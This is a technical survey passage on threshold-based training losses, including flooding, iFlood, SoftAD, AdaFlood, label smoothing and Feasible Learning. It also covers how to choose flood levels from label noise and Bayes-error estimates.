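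### Evidence that flooding finds flat regions

Ishida and colleagues conjectured that under flooding the model takes a random walk at a roughly constant loss and eventually reaches a flat region. To test for flatness, they perturbed the weights and plotted how the loss changed. They did this when the batch loss first fell below the flood level and again at the end of training. Between those two points, the test loss became lower and flatter, although the training loss stayed near the flood level.

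These plots fit a random walk, but they also fit Karakida and colleagues' explanation that flooding moves the model systematically towards smaller gradients. They tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of 0.05. The gradient began to shrink around the tenth epoch, when the loss came close to the flood level. Larger initial step sizes led to smaller final gradients, as the theory predicts, because the implicit penalty gets stronger as the step size grows. Without flooding, the final gradient was close to zero at every step size. A flooded model therefore doesn't have a smaller gradient than an ordinary one, and the useful comparison is between flooded models held at the same loss.

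Even if flooding finds flat regions, that doesn't guarantee better predictions on new data. Holland and Nakatani note that models in flat regions often do well, but cite earlier work showing that models can also do well outside them.

### The connection with sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method from 2021, explicitly looks for flat regions by trying to lower the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. In practice, it takes a trial step uphill, computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient as a descent step. Flooding also computes a gradient after a step uphill, but applies it without first returning to the original weights.

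At x = −0.957 in the example above, an ascent step leads to −1.052, where the slope is also −1.052. Flooding then descends from −1.052 to −0.947. A simplified SAM with the same step sizes uses that slope to descend from −0.957 to −0.851. SAM therefore lowers the loss and penalises the gradient in one update, whereas a pair of flooding steps only penalises the gradient. Each SAM update takes two gradient computations, about twice the computation of an ordinary step, while a flooding step takes one.

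Karakida and colleagues also studied methods that explicitly add a gradient penalty to the loss. They analysed a simple network in which each effective weight is a difference of two squares. A penalty computed from a small uphill step favoured sparse solutions, with few large weights. Using a downhill step could weaken or even reverse this preference. It is unclear which result applies to flooding. When flooding alternates strictly between descent and ascent, points below the flood level follow the uphill formula and points above it follow the downhill one, within a single run.

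### One threshold for each example

Flooding compares the level with an average, so it can push an individual example the wrong way. *iFlood*, short for individual flood, applies the threshold to each example's loss before averaging. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *iFlood*, define its objective as the average of

|Lᵢ − b| + b,

where Lᵢ is the loss of example i. Each example then contributes a descent step if its own loss is above b and an ascent step if it is below. With a batch size of 1, flooding and iFlood are identical.

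The table illustrates the difference with two examples that each depend on a separate weight, so training on one doesn't change the other's margin. It shows how one step of size 1 changes the two margins under the logistic loss with a flood level of 0.10. It also includes SoftAD, Holland and Nakatani's method.

| Losses of the two examples | Average loss | Flooding | iFlood | SoftAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
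| 0.02 and 0.30 | 0.16 | +0.0099, +0.1296 | −0.0099, +0.1296 | −0.0008, +0.0254 |
| 0.02 and 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.0099, −0.0653 | −0.0099, +0.0653 | −0.0008, +0.0026 |

In the first row, the average loss is above the flood level, so flooding enlarges both margins, even though the first example's loss is already well below 0.10. In the second row, the average loss is below the flood level, so flooding shrinks both margins, which moves the second example's loss further from 0.10. iFlood moves each example's loss towards 0.10 in both rows.

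Xie and colleagues argue that flooded models can behave inconsistently because flooding allows very unequal losses as long as their average is b. iFlood reaches its minimum only when every example has a loss of b. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with b = 0.03, the individual losses were widely spread under flooding but clustered tightly around 0.03 under iFlood. A loss of 0.03 corresponds to a probability of about 0.97 for the correct label.

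Label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to keep some probability on the wrong classes, can produce a similar result. Xie and colleagues show that iFlood can be set to give the correct label the same probability as label smoothing. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1 in their formula, that probability is 0.918, which corresponds to a flood level of 0.085. Label smoothing then divides the remaining 0.082 evenly among the nine wrong classes. iFlood doesn't specify how to divide it, so for a picture of a cat, the model can give "dog" more probability than "lorry".

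The link to gradient penalties is less direct for iFlood. The two-step identity for the average loss applies only if all examples start on the same side of the flood level and cross it together, which is unlikely with a large training set.

### A gradual change from descent to ascent

iFlood still switches abruptly. An example with a loss just above b gets a full descent step, and one with a loss just below b gets a full ascent step. SoftAD, short for soft ascent-descent, keeps the separate threshold for each example but replaces the sign with a smooth weight. Holland and Nakatani multiply the gradient of each example by

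(Lᵢ − b) / √((Lᵢ − b)² + 1).

SoftAD averages the penalty √((Lᵢ − b)² + 1) − 1 over the examples, where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. The derivative of this penalty, (Lᵢ − b)/√((Lᵢ − b)² + 1), is the weight on that example's gradient. The weight is zero when the loss equals b, positive above it and negative below it. A loss 0.1 above b gives a weight of about 0.10, and a loss 2 above b gives 0.89. The weight never exceeds 1, so even an example with a huge loss gets no more than its ordinary gradient.

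The ascent is much gentler than the descent, because an ordinary classification loss can't be negative and so can fall at most b below the level. With b = 0.10, the ascent weight never exceeds 0.10 in size. In the table above, SoftAD reduces the first example's margin by less than a tenth as much as iFlood does.

On f(x) = x²/2, SoftAD approaches the level smoothly and never crosses it in this run. After seven steps, when flooding first crosses the level, SoftAD has reached only x = −1.295. It then keeps approaching −1, and near the end each step removes about a tenth of the remaining distance. Because it doesn't cross the level, it doesn't produce the alternation that gives flooding its gradient penalty. If every example reaches a loss of exactly b, all the example weights are zero and SoftAD stops, whether the region is flat or steep. So if SoftAD improves predictions on new data, the two-step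 identity is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Different levels for different examples

iFlood and SoftAD give every example the same target, although some are harder than others. A clear photograph of a cat may deserve a loss near zero, while a blurred or mislabelled one may not. Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *AdaFlood*, therefore give each example its own level θᵢ and train on the average of |Lᵢ − θᵢ| + θᵢ.

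To set the levels, they split the training set into parts and train auxiliary models, each with one part held out. An example's level depends on the probability p that an auxiliary model gives to its label without having trained on it. Using the auxiliary model's loss directly would be risky, because a confidently wrong model would set a very high level and push the main model towards the same mistake. Bae and colleagues therefore mix p with the given label:

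θᵢ = −log((1 − γ)p + γ),

where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the level is the auxiliary model's own loss, and at γ = 1 every level is zero, which turns flooding off.

| Probability p from the auxiliary model | Level with γ = 0 | Level with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

The formula also caps every flood level at −log γ. With γ = 0.5, the cap is 0.69, so a model that meets its targets gives each example's label a probability of at least one half and still fits the whole training set.

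Bae and colleagues followed three CIFAR-10 images during training: an easy one, a horse that models usually misclassify as a cow, and one with a wrong label. iFlood brought the loss on all three to 0.03. With AdaFlood, the loss on the easy image fell towards zero, while the losses on the other two stayed higher.

They also give a theoretical argument for using a separate flood level for each example. Suppose each θᵢ equals the best possible model's loss on example i. That model then minimises the AdaFlood objective. A model that has memorised every label, and so has zero loss everywhere, gets a value twice as high. This advantage depends on accurate estimates of the levels. If every level is half as large as it should be, the two models get the same value.

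Training the auxiliary models takes extra compute, although the levels can be reused in many later training runs. For larger networks, Bae and colleagues train one auxiliary model on all the data. For each part of the data, they then reset the model's last few layers and retrain it without that part. This takes less compute, but the layers they don't reset were already trained on the held-out examples. On CIFAR-10, the resulting levels had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those from 50 separately trained models, so the shortcut preserves much, but not all, of the ordering.

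Class-wise flooding is a simpler scheme for data in which some classes are rare, and it needs no auxiliary model. In *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification*, Aizawa, Naito and Fukuda (2025) set the flood level for every example in a class by multiplying a base level by that class's share of the training data. The aim is to limit how far the model fits the common classes, which it learns quickly, while it keeps learning the rare ones.

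Aizawa and colleagues tested the formula on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the ten classes get steadily smaller from first to last. When the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest, their shares are about 40% and 0.4%, so a base level of 0.1 gives them levels of 0.04 and 0.0004. Aizawa and colleagues acknowledge that levels this close to zero leave the rare classes with almost no flooding. With ten classes of equal size, the formula still lowers the level and amounts to iFlood at a tenth of the base level.

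AdaFlood and class-wise flooding can treat the same example in opposite ways. An auxiliary model that has seen few examples of a rare class often does badly on it, so AdaFlood tends to set a high flood level for those examples, while class-wise flooding sets a low one. A high level makes sense if an example is hard because its label is unreliable, but if it is hard only because the class is rare, a high level discourages the model from learning what it lacks. The auxiliary model's loss alone can't distinguish these two cases.

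*Jitter* (Cai, 2021) draws the flood level from a probability distribution instead of fixing it. The user still has to choose the distribution, and the level doesn't depend on how hard an example is or how rare its class is.

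## Limiting each example separately: capped scores and loss constraints

iFlood returns each example's loss to a chosen level by switching the sign of its gradient. Some common losses do something similar without a switch, because each example has a best score and the loss rises on both sides of it. Feasible Learning, a method from 2025, instead sets an upper bound on every example's loss and gradually stops training on the examples that stay below it.

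### Squared loss

The squared loss is the squared difference between the label and the score. With labels of +1 and −1, it equals (1 − z)² at a margin of z. It is identical to the squared hinge loss up to a margin of 1. Beyond 1, it increases with the margin, with a slope of +2 at a margin of 2 and +18 at a margin of 10, so minimizing it pulls the margin back toward 1.

For a linear model, this pull can cause mistakes. The hinge example has three label-signed points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 5). The weights (1, 1) classify all three correctly, but give the distant point a margin of 15 and a squared loss of 196. The total loss is lowest, at 1.56, with weights of about (−0.11, 0.44). These weights reduce the distant point's margin to 1.11, but they misclassify the first point by giving it a negative margin, even though the data are separable.

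According to *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026), a loss with a finite best score clusters a linear classifier's margins around that score instead of enlarging the smallest one. With squared loss and more examples than input dimensions, the weights point in the direction that minimizes the spread of the margins relative to their average. This is the direction given by Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936.

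Clustering can also help, as Beck and colleagues show for data in which one direction carries the label without any noise and all the others carry only noise. If the loss has a finite best score, minimising it gives perfect accuracy on new data whenever the examples outnumber the dimensions, because only weights along the informative direction then give every training example exactly the best score. Without a finite best score, the examples must outnumber the dimensions by two to one, because with fewer, using the noise can enlarge the model's margins. The theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features, although they saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers trained on the fixed features of an image network.

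A flexible network can avoid the conflict in the three-point example by giving every training example a score equal to its label. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) reports that squared loss matched or beat the accuracy of cross-entropy on 22 of 28 classification tasks. Its advantage persisted when networks were trained with each loss for the number of epochs that worked best for cross-entropy. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that squared loss tended to do better on language tasks, while cross-entropy was usually slightly better on images.

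### Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes its target. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it to make image classifiers less confident. In ordinary cross-entropy, the target probability is 1 for the correct class. With K classes and a smoothing strength e, label smoothing lowers that target to 1 − e + e/K and raises the target for each wrong class from 0 to e/K.

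The gradient of the loss on each class's score is the model's probability for that class minus its target. All the gradients are zero when the probabilities equal the targets. Cross-entropy models compute probabilities with the softmax function, under which the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their scores. The best gap between the correct class and any wrong class is therefore

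ln[(1 − e + e/K) / (e/K)] = ln(1 + K(1 − e)/e).

For K = 10 and e = 0.1, the best gap is ln 91, or about 4.51, and the correct class has a probability of 0.91. As e approaches zero, the best gap grows without limit and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

Label smoothing penalizes gaps larger than this, as *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) explains from the sign of the gradient. Training raises the correct class's score while its probability is below the target and lowers it once the probability is above. The upward push can be much stronger than the downward one. In the ten-class example, the gradient on the correct score is −0.81 when all scores are equal, but it can never exceed +0.09. The gradient of the squared loss has no such limit. On the three points above, label smoothing with e = 0.1 gives weights of about (0.025, 0.985), which classify every point correctly, though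 the first only narrowly.

Trained networks end up near the predicted gap. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured the gap on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The paper divides e among the wrong classes only, so its formula is ln((K − 1)(1 − e)/e), which gives 9.1 for K = 1,000 and e = 0.1. On validation images, the gaps between the highest score and the average of the others centred on 9.1, with fewer extreme gaps than without smoothing.

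Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing changed accuracy little but improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, smoothing reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 15.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

They also found that label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from a larger "teacher" network's probabilities. Smoothing pushes the teacher toward the same gap between the correct class and every wrong class, which erases information about which wrong classes an image resembles. A teacher trained on handwritten digits without smoothing had a test error of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. When smoothing replaced another regulariser, the teacher's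 error fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%.

Smoothing can also make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. With ten classes and e = 0.1, it adds a downward push of 0.09 to the highest score when the prediction is correct, but an upward push of 0.01 when the prediction is wrong. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) identifies this difference as a problem for systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low.

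### Margin-based label smoothing

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, object that label smoothing adds a pull towards equal scores at every gap, even a small one. Their alternative, margin-based label smoothing, applies a penalty only above a chosen limit m. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ Σₖ max(0, s_max − sₖ − m),

where sₖ is the score of class k, s_max is the highest score and λ is the weight of the penalty.

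The penalty has no effect until a gap exceeds the limit, so cross-entropy enlarges the gap as usual up to that point, after which the stronger penalty shrinks it. With ten classes, m = 6 and λ = 0.1, cross-entropy pushes each wrong score down with a force of only about 0.002 once all the gaps reach 6, while the penalty pushes it up with a force of 0.1. The total loss is therefore lowest at a gap of exactly m. The penalty is a reversed hinge loss, but because cross-entropy never goes flat, the gradient of the combined loss changes sign at the limit instead of vanishing. The penalty also applies when the highest score belongs to a wrong class, so it limits confident mistakes too.

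| Loss | Best value | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | margin of 1 | Punished, by a pull that grows with the excess |
| Label smoothing, K = 10, e = 0.1 | gap of 4.51 | Punished, by a pull of at most 0.09 |
| Margin-based label smoothing, m = 6 | gap of 6 | Punished, by a nearly constant pull set by λ |

Liu and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 with m = 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 3.73 percentage points with cross-entropy, 3.17 with label smoothing and 1.64 with their method. Accuracy was 65.0%, 65.8% and 64.7%, respectively. On the harder task of telling 200 bird species apart, the differences were 6.75, 5.16 and 2.78 points, and their method was also slightly more accurate than the other two. They did not test whether these gains hold when new data differ from the training data.

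### Feasible Learning: a bound in place of a minimum

Training with any of these three losses still minimises an average, so a model can do badly on one example if it does well enough on others. A constraint on each example's loss rules this out. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of training under constraints, as an alternative to adding penalties and tuning their weights by trial and error. Its constraints limit average losses, for instance over a group of people, so they still allow failures on individual examples.

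Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, place a constraint on every training example and drop the usual objective altogether. Their problem is

minimise 0, subject to Lᵢ ≤ c for every example i,

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and c is the bound. The objective is a constant, so it gives no reason to prefer one model over another. Any model that meets every bound is a solution, including one that has memorised the training set with zero loss.

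For cross-entropy, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so a bound of c on the loss means p ≥ e^(−c). A bound of 0.1 requires a probability of at least 0.905. Any bound below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees that the model classifies every training example correctly.

### How the multipliers work

To find such a model, Ramirez and colleagues give each example a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, a weight that is never negative and that records how hard its constraint has been to satisfy. Training looks for a balance point of

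Σᵢ λᵢ(Lᵢ − c),

which the model's weights w try to lower and the multipliers try to raise. The method alternates between two updates:

- λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η₁(Lᵢ − c))
- w ← w − η₂ Σᵢ λᵢ∇Lᵢ

Here η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. The multipliers start at zero and are updated first, since otherwise the first update to the weights would do nothing. With batches, each step changes only the multipliers of the examples in the batch. The weight update is ordinary gradient descent with each example's loss scaled separately, so the method adds little overhead if the model has many more weights than training examples.

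While an example's loss is above c, its multiplier grows. Once the loss falls below c, the multiplier shrinks by η₁(c − Lᵢ) at each update until it reaches zero. The example then stops affecting training unless its loss rises above c again, which makes the multiplier grow. Because the multiplier can't become negative, Feasible Learning never trains the model to raise a loss, whereas iFlood does so when an example's loss falls below its threshold.

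However, the multiplier takes time to shrink, and training keeps lowering the loss in the meantime. The table shows this for the one-weight model from the first section under the logistic loss, with c = 0.1 and both step sizes equal to 1. The bound corresponds to a weight of 2.25.

| Step | Multiplier | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.196 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.087 |
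| 20 | 1.13 | 3.33 | 0.035 |
| 30 | 0.44 | 3.56 | 0.028 |
| 37 | 0 | 3.59 | 0.027 |

The model meets the bound at step 8, but the multiplier is then close to its largest value and takes another 29 steps to reach zero. By then the loss is about a quarter of the bound, and nothing brings it back up. Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Even with infinitely small ones, the weight ends at about 3.6, whatever the ratio between the two step sizes. Ramirez and colleagues suggest a controller that responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total, which reduces the delay. Even without a delay, some examples may end well below the bound because that is the only way the model can meet the bound on the others.

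### When no model can meet the bound

If the training set contains the same input twice, once with each label, no model can give both labels a probability of 0.905. In the one-weight model, both losses are 0.69 at w = 0 and their gradients cancel, so the weight doesn't move. But both multipliers grow by 0.59 at every step, without limit. In a larger model, such multipliers can eventually dominate the updates and make training unstable.

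Ramirez and colleagues therefore propose a second version, Resilient Feasible Learning, which adds a slack uᵢ ≥ 0 to each bound:

minimise (α/2) Σᵢ uᵢ², subject to Lᵢ ≤ c + uᵢ.

If some model meets all the original bounds, the best slacks are zero and the solutions are the same as before. Otherwise, the method relaxes the bounds as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared slacks. Support vector machines use slack similarly when no boundary separates the data.

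For given multipliers, the best slack is λᵢ/α. Substituting this changes the multiplier update to

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η₁(Lᵢ − c − λᵢ/α)).

The new term makes each multiplier decay, and at a fixed loss above c it settles at α(Lᵢ − c). With α = 1, both multipliers in the contradictory pair stop growing at 0.59. Substituting the settled value as well turns the whole problem into minimising

(α/2) Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − c)².

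This formula is a squared hinge on the loss instead of the margin. In principle, one could minimise it directly, without multipliers, but doing so on CIFAR-10 gave clearly lower accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues attribute this to gradients that become very large for high losses and very small for low ones.

### What the experiments found

Ramirez and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training on the average loss in three settings:

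- **Image classification:** ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with a cross-entropy bound of 0.51, which requires a probability of 0.6 on the correct class.
- **Age regression:** ResNet-18 trained to estimate age from 4,438 face photographs in the UTKFace collection. The loss is the squared error after rescaling ages to a variance of 1. The bound is zero, which no model can meet because some photographs appear twice with different ages.
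- **Preference training:** an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the 3-billion-parameter Zephyr, fine-tuned on 12,859 pairs of answers from the Orca data set. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The results are for the slack version only.

| Setting | Method | Training loss: average | Training loss: highest | Test loss: average | Test loss: highest |
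|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.002 | 2.37 | 0.298 | 12.83 |
| | Feasible | 0.014 | 5.42 | 0.341 | 14.67 |
| | With slack, α = 0.001 | 0.479 | 2.01 | 0.646 | 5.29 |
| UTKFace | Ordinary | 0.026 | 0.37 | 0.417 | 11.12 |
| | Feasible | 0.083 | 0.87 | 0.474 | 12.39 |
| | With slack, α = 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.379 | 11.42 |
| Llama | Ordinary | 0.387 | 3.77 | 0.395 | 3.40 |
| | With slack | 0.401 | 2.84 | 0.424 | 2.69 |
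| Zephyr | Ordinary | 0.269 | 3.35 | 0.402 | 7.42 |
| | With slack | 0.321 | 1.37 | 0.457 | 5.35 |

On CIFAR-10, plain Feasible Learning did not satisfy its constraints. Its highest training loss was more than ten times the bound, and higher than under ordinary training. Its average loss was far below the bound, so training had pushed most examples well past the threshold. Test accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.8%.

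The slack version with α = 0.001 came much closer to stopping at the threshold, with an average training loss just below 0.51. The step size for the multipliers was 0.0001, so each multiplier lost a tenth of its value at every update, and old violations soon had little effect on it. With α = 1, each multiplier lost only 0.01% per update, and the results were close to those of plain Feasible Learning. The smaller α also cut the highest test loss by more than half but doubled the average. Its accuracy was 92.5%.

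Much of the improvement on the worst examples must come from giving high losses more weight rather than from the bound itself. With c = 0, where there is no threshold to stop at, the same α gave a highest test loss of 7.17, an average of 0.309 and an accuracy of 92.8%.

On UTKFace, the impossible bound worsened both the average error and the highest test error of plain Feasible Learning, and adding slack fixed only the average. However, plain Feasible Learning did not consistently do worse than ordinary training. In another set of runs with the same bound, its average test error was 0.407, against 0.449 for ordinary training.

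The preference results show the intended trade-off most clearly. The highest test loss fell by 21% for Llama and 28% for Zephyr, while the average rose by 7% and 14%. Llama's highest DPO loss was still 2.69, which means that on the worst pair it assigned the preferred answer only about a 7% chance of being the better one. Because of the cost, Ramirez and colleagues did not test how these results depend on α or the step sizes.

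The multipliers also show how hard each example was to fit, even when its final loss is low. The UTKFace photographs with the largest multipliers included a blurred image, an unusually old person and a repeated subject with conflicting labels. The network eventually fitted these examples with low error.

Ramirez and colleagues do not claim that Feasible Learning is better than ordinary training, since the right balance between examples depends on the application. They leave open which statistical goals it suits, and they warn that finding a good α may take extensive tuning.

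### From training examples to new ones

Meeting a bound on every training example doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) studied when constraints learned from a sample carry over to the whole population. Their method keeps the average loss as its objective and adds a bound for each example, so it continues to lower losses that already meet the bound.

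They show that the difficulty comes from rare examples that strongly influence the solution. In one illustration, the population produces values of x between 0 and 1, and the task is to choose a number as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any possible x. The right answer is 0, but the answer based on a training set is the smallest x in it. If values near 0 are rare enough, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log N for N examples.

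Such influential examples have large multipliers, and Boero and colleagues limit their effect by capping every multiplier at a value γ. This corresponds to replacing the squared penalty on the slack above with a linear one, γuᵢ, which amounts to adding an ordinary hinge, γ max(0, Lᵢ − c), to the average loss. A linear penalty tends to concentrate the relaxation on a few examples and leave the other bounds intact.

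They tested the method on predicting whether a group of cooperating AI agents would solve a programming problem. The training data contained far fewer problems from HumanEval than from MBPP. Compared with ordinary training, the capped version lowered the test loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and raised accuracy there by 10.0%. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, because most of the increase came from examples that the model still classified correctly.

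## Setting the threshold

The user chooses the threshold, and its meaning depends on the loss. A margin threshold is a score, so lowering it stops training earlier, whereas a flood level is a loss and has to be raised to have the same effect. For a single example under the logistic loss, a flood level of 0.2 corresponds to a margin of 1.51, and a level of 0.5 to a margin of 0.43.

### Margins have no natural scale

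The hinge loss's threshold of 1 is a convention. Lyu and Li point out that a fully connected or convolutional network is homogeneous if it uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and has no bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their outputs. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by a positive constant multiplies every score by that constant raised to the network's degree, which is its number of layers. In a three-layer network, multiplying the weights by 1.26 therefore about doubles every score and margin without changing any decision. With 50 layers, increasing the weights by 1.4% has the same effect.

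As with the support vector machine, a margin of 1 therefore means little unless something limits the size of the weights.

Weight decay provides a limit, but its strength and the threshold are not independent choices. Suppose training minimises the average of max(0, m − z) plus λ‖w‖², where m is the threshold and λ the strength of the penalty. For a network of degree L, dividing the weights by m^(1/L) turns this into the ordinary hinge loss with a threshold of 1 and a penalty of strength

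λ m^(2/L − 1).

In a linear model, raising the threshold from 1 to 10 is equivalent to making the weight decay ten times stronger. In a two-layer network, it changes the size of the best weights but not how the network classifies any input. In a three-layer network, it is equivalent to roughly halving the weight decay. It is therefore simpler to leave the threshold at 1 and tune the weight decay.

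Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) fix the scale directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They rescale every input to the same length and reset each layer's weights to a fixed size after every step. They train with the squared loss and a target score of α, so if the loss reaches zero, every training example has a normalised margin of exactly α.

They used this method to test whether a larger normalised margin improves predictions. With 1,000 MNIST digits and a target of 1, a network trained on the correct labels reached a test accuracy of 81%. A network trained on random labels with a target of 100 had larger normalised margins but a test accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing. In a more standard set-up, however, test performance closely followed the normalised margin. A larger target may therefore help on some tasks, but no single value suits them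 all.

Some face-recognition losses also fix the scale, by giving the features and each class's weights a length of 1. Each score is then a cosine between −1 and 1, which limits the margin any model can reach. With C classes and enough feature dimensions, the largest gap all the classes can have at once is C/(C − 1), or 1.11 for ten classes. In two dimensions, the largest gap for ten classes is 0.19. *CosFace* (2018) reports that training fails to converge if the required margin is too large, and *AdaCos* (2019) adds that too small a margin has little effect. These losses multiply the cosines by a scale factor before computing probabilities. *AdaCos* shows that reducing this factor has much the same effect as raising the margin, so it tunes only the factor.

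### Why label noise is a guide to the flood level

In classification, enlarging the weights changes the flooded loss because cross-entropy depends on the model's probabilities. This makes the flood level a meaningful number, measured in nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). The amount of noise in the labels can guide the choice of its value.

Suppose two classes are perfectly separable, but 10% of the labels flip at random. The best possible model gives the original class a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.105 on an example with an unflipped label and 2.30 on one with a flipped label, which averages 0.325. This average is the entropy of the flips,

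H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

with p = 0.1. No model can have a lower expected loss on new examples with the same noise. The training loss can fall well below it, but only if the model learns which training labels happened to flip, and this is useless for new examples. A flood level close to the entropy should therefore discourage memorisation of the noise.

Ishida and colleagues tested flooding on small synthetic data sets in which they flipped 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels. One was two Gaussian clouds of points in ten dimensions, and another was two intertwined spirals. They chose the flood level with the best validation accuracy, and the table gives its average over ten trials.

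| Labels flipped | Entropy of the flips | Chosen level, two Gaussians | Chosen level, spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The chosen level rises with the noise on both data sets, but it matches the entropy only roughly. One reason is that the Gaussian clouds overlap, so even without flipped labels the best possible classifier is wrong 5.7% of the time. With the overlap included, the lowest possible expected loss is about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.39 at the three noise levels, so the close match between 0.325 and 0.32 in the last row is a coincidence.

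All six chosen levels are below the lowest expected loss. This is unsurprising because any fitted model does somewhat better on its training examples than on new ones. Even a logistic regression with 11 weights, fitted to 100 examples, has a training loss about 11/(2 × 100) = 0.055 below the true model's, by a standard large-sample approximation.

The choice of level was also imprecise. The Gaussian experiments used 100 validation examples, so each example changed the accuracy by one percentage point, and quite different levels could easily give the same accuracy. The chosen level's standard deviation across trials was 0.08 to 0.10 on the Gaussians and 0.01 to 0.05 on the spiral. Accuracy is also an imprecise guide to the best loss, since a model can be too confident or too cautious and still make the same predictions.

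If the noise is uncertain, there is some reason to prefer a lower flood level. Ishida and colleagues proved that, for a fixed model, the flooded loss estimates the true expected loss at least as well as the ordinary training loss does, as long as the flood level is no higher than the true loss. For example, if the true loss is 0.30 and the training loss is 0.02, a flood level of 0.10 gives a flooded loss of 0.18, which is closer to the truth. A level of 0.50 gives 0.98, which is much further away. The result does not establish which model training will find. Sugiyama (2024) concludes in the lecture slides *Training Error and Bayes Error in Deep Learning* that a smaller level is safer.

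### Searching with a validation set

The usual way to choose a flood level is to train a model at each of several levels and keep the level whose model does best on validation data. Ishida and colleagues tried 51 levels on the synthetic data, from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, and 11 on the image benchmarks, from 0 to 0.10. Each run lasted 500 epochs, so a benchmark search took 5,500 epochs for each combination of data set, model and other settings. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation. The search also needs validation data, so they held back 15% or 20% of the original training set.

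The search can rule out flooding when it doesn't help, because a flood level of zero is ordinary training. Zero was the best level in two of the 24 benchmark comparisons.

The right range of flood levels to search depends on the loss. Bae and colleagues tried 28 levels between 0.01 and 1 for image classification. To predict when events such as taxi pick-ups would happen, they searched from −50 to 5, because the loss there is the negative logarithm of a probability density and can be negative. Measuring time in seconds instead of hours adds log 3,600, or about 8.2, to this loss, so the flood level has to rise by the same amount.

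### Estimating the noise directly

Knowing how noisy the labels are could replace the search for a threshold, or at least narrow it. Most research on estimating this noise estimates the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. But a flood level should be compared with the Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss.

With two classes and a Bayes error of 5%, the lowest expected cross-entropy can be anywhere from 0.069 to 0.199. It is 0.069 if a tenth of the examples have labels as random as a coin toss and the rest are certain, and 0.199 if every label has the same 5% chance of being wrong. So even if the Bayes error is known exactly, the flood level is uncertain by a factor of almost three.

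*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error from soft labels, which give the probability c that an example belongs to the first of two classes. The best classifier picks the more likely class and is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c), so the estimate is the average of this probability over the examples. It needs neither a trained model nor the inputs. With 1,000 exact soft labels, it is within 2.2 percentage points of the true Bayes error with at least 95% probability. The average entropy of the same labels gives the Bayes risk directly, which avoids the conversion problem.

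Soft labels usually come from asking several people and taking the share who choose each class. With few people, this makes the labels look too certain. If both classes are equally likely for an example and three people label it, they all agree a quarter of the time, and the expected value of min(c, 1 − c), where c is the share choosing one class, is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that this bias is always downward and much smaller than earlier theory allowed. For CIFAR-10 grouped into two classes, with about 50 labels per image, they bound the bias at 0.28 percentage points, while the earlier bound was 56.

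A more serious problem arises when the annotators' task is harder than the original labelling. The people who provided the soft labels for CIFAR-10 saw only the shrunken images, whereas the original labels started from image searches made before the images were shrunk. The soft labels therefore overstate the uncertainty. Ishida and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer, an image network, had a lower test error than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. When they drew new test labels from the annotators' answers, the network's error rose to about the estimated level or slightly above it. The estimate was reasonable for the annotators' labels but too high for the original ones, so a flood level based on it would also be too high.

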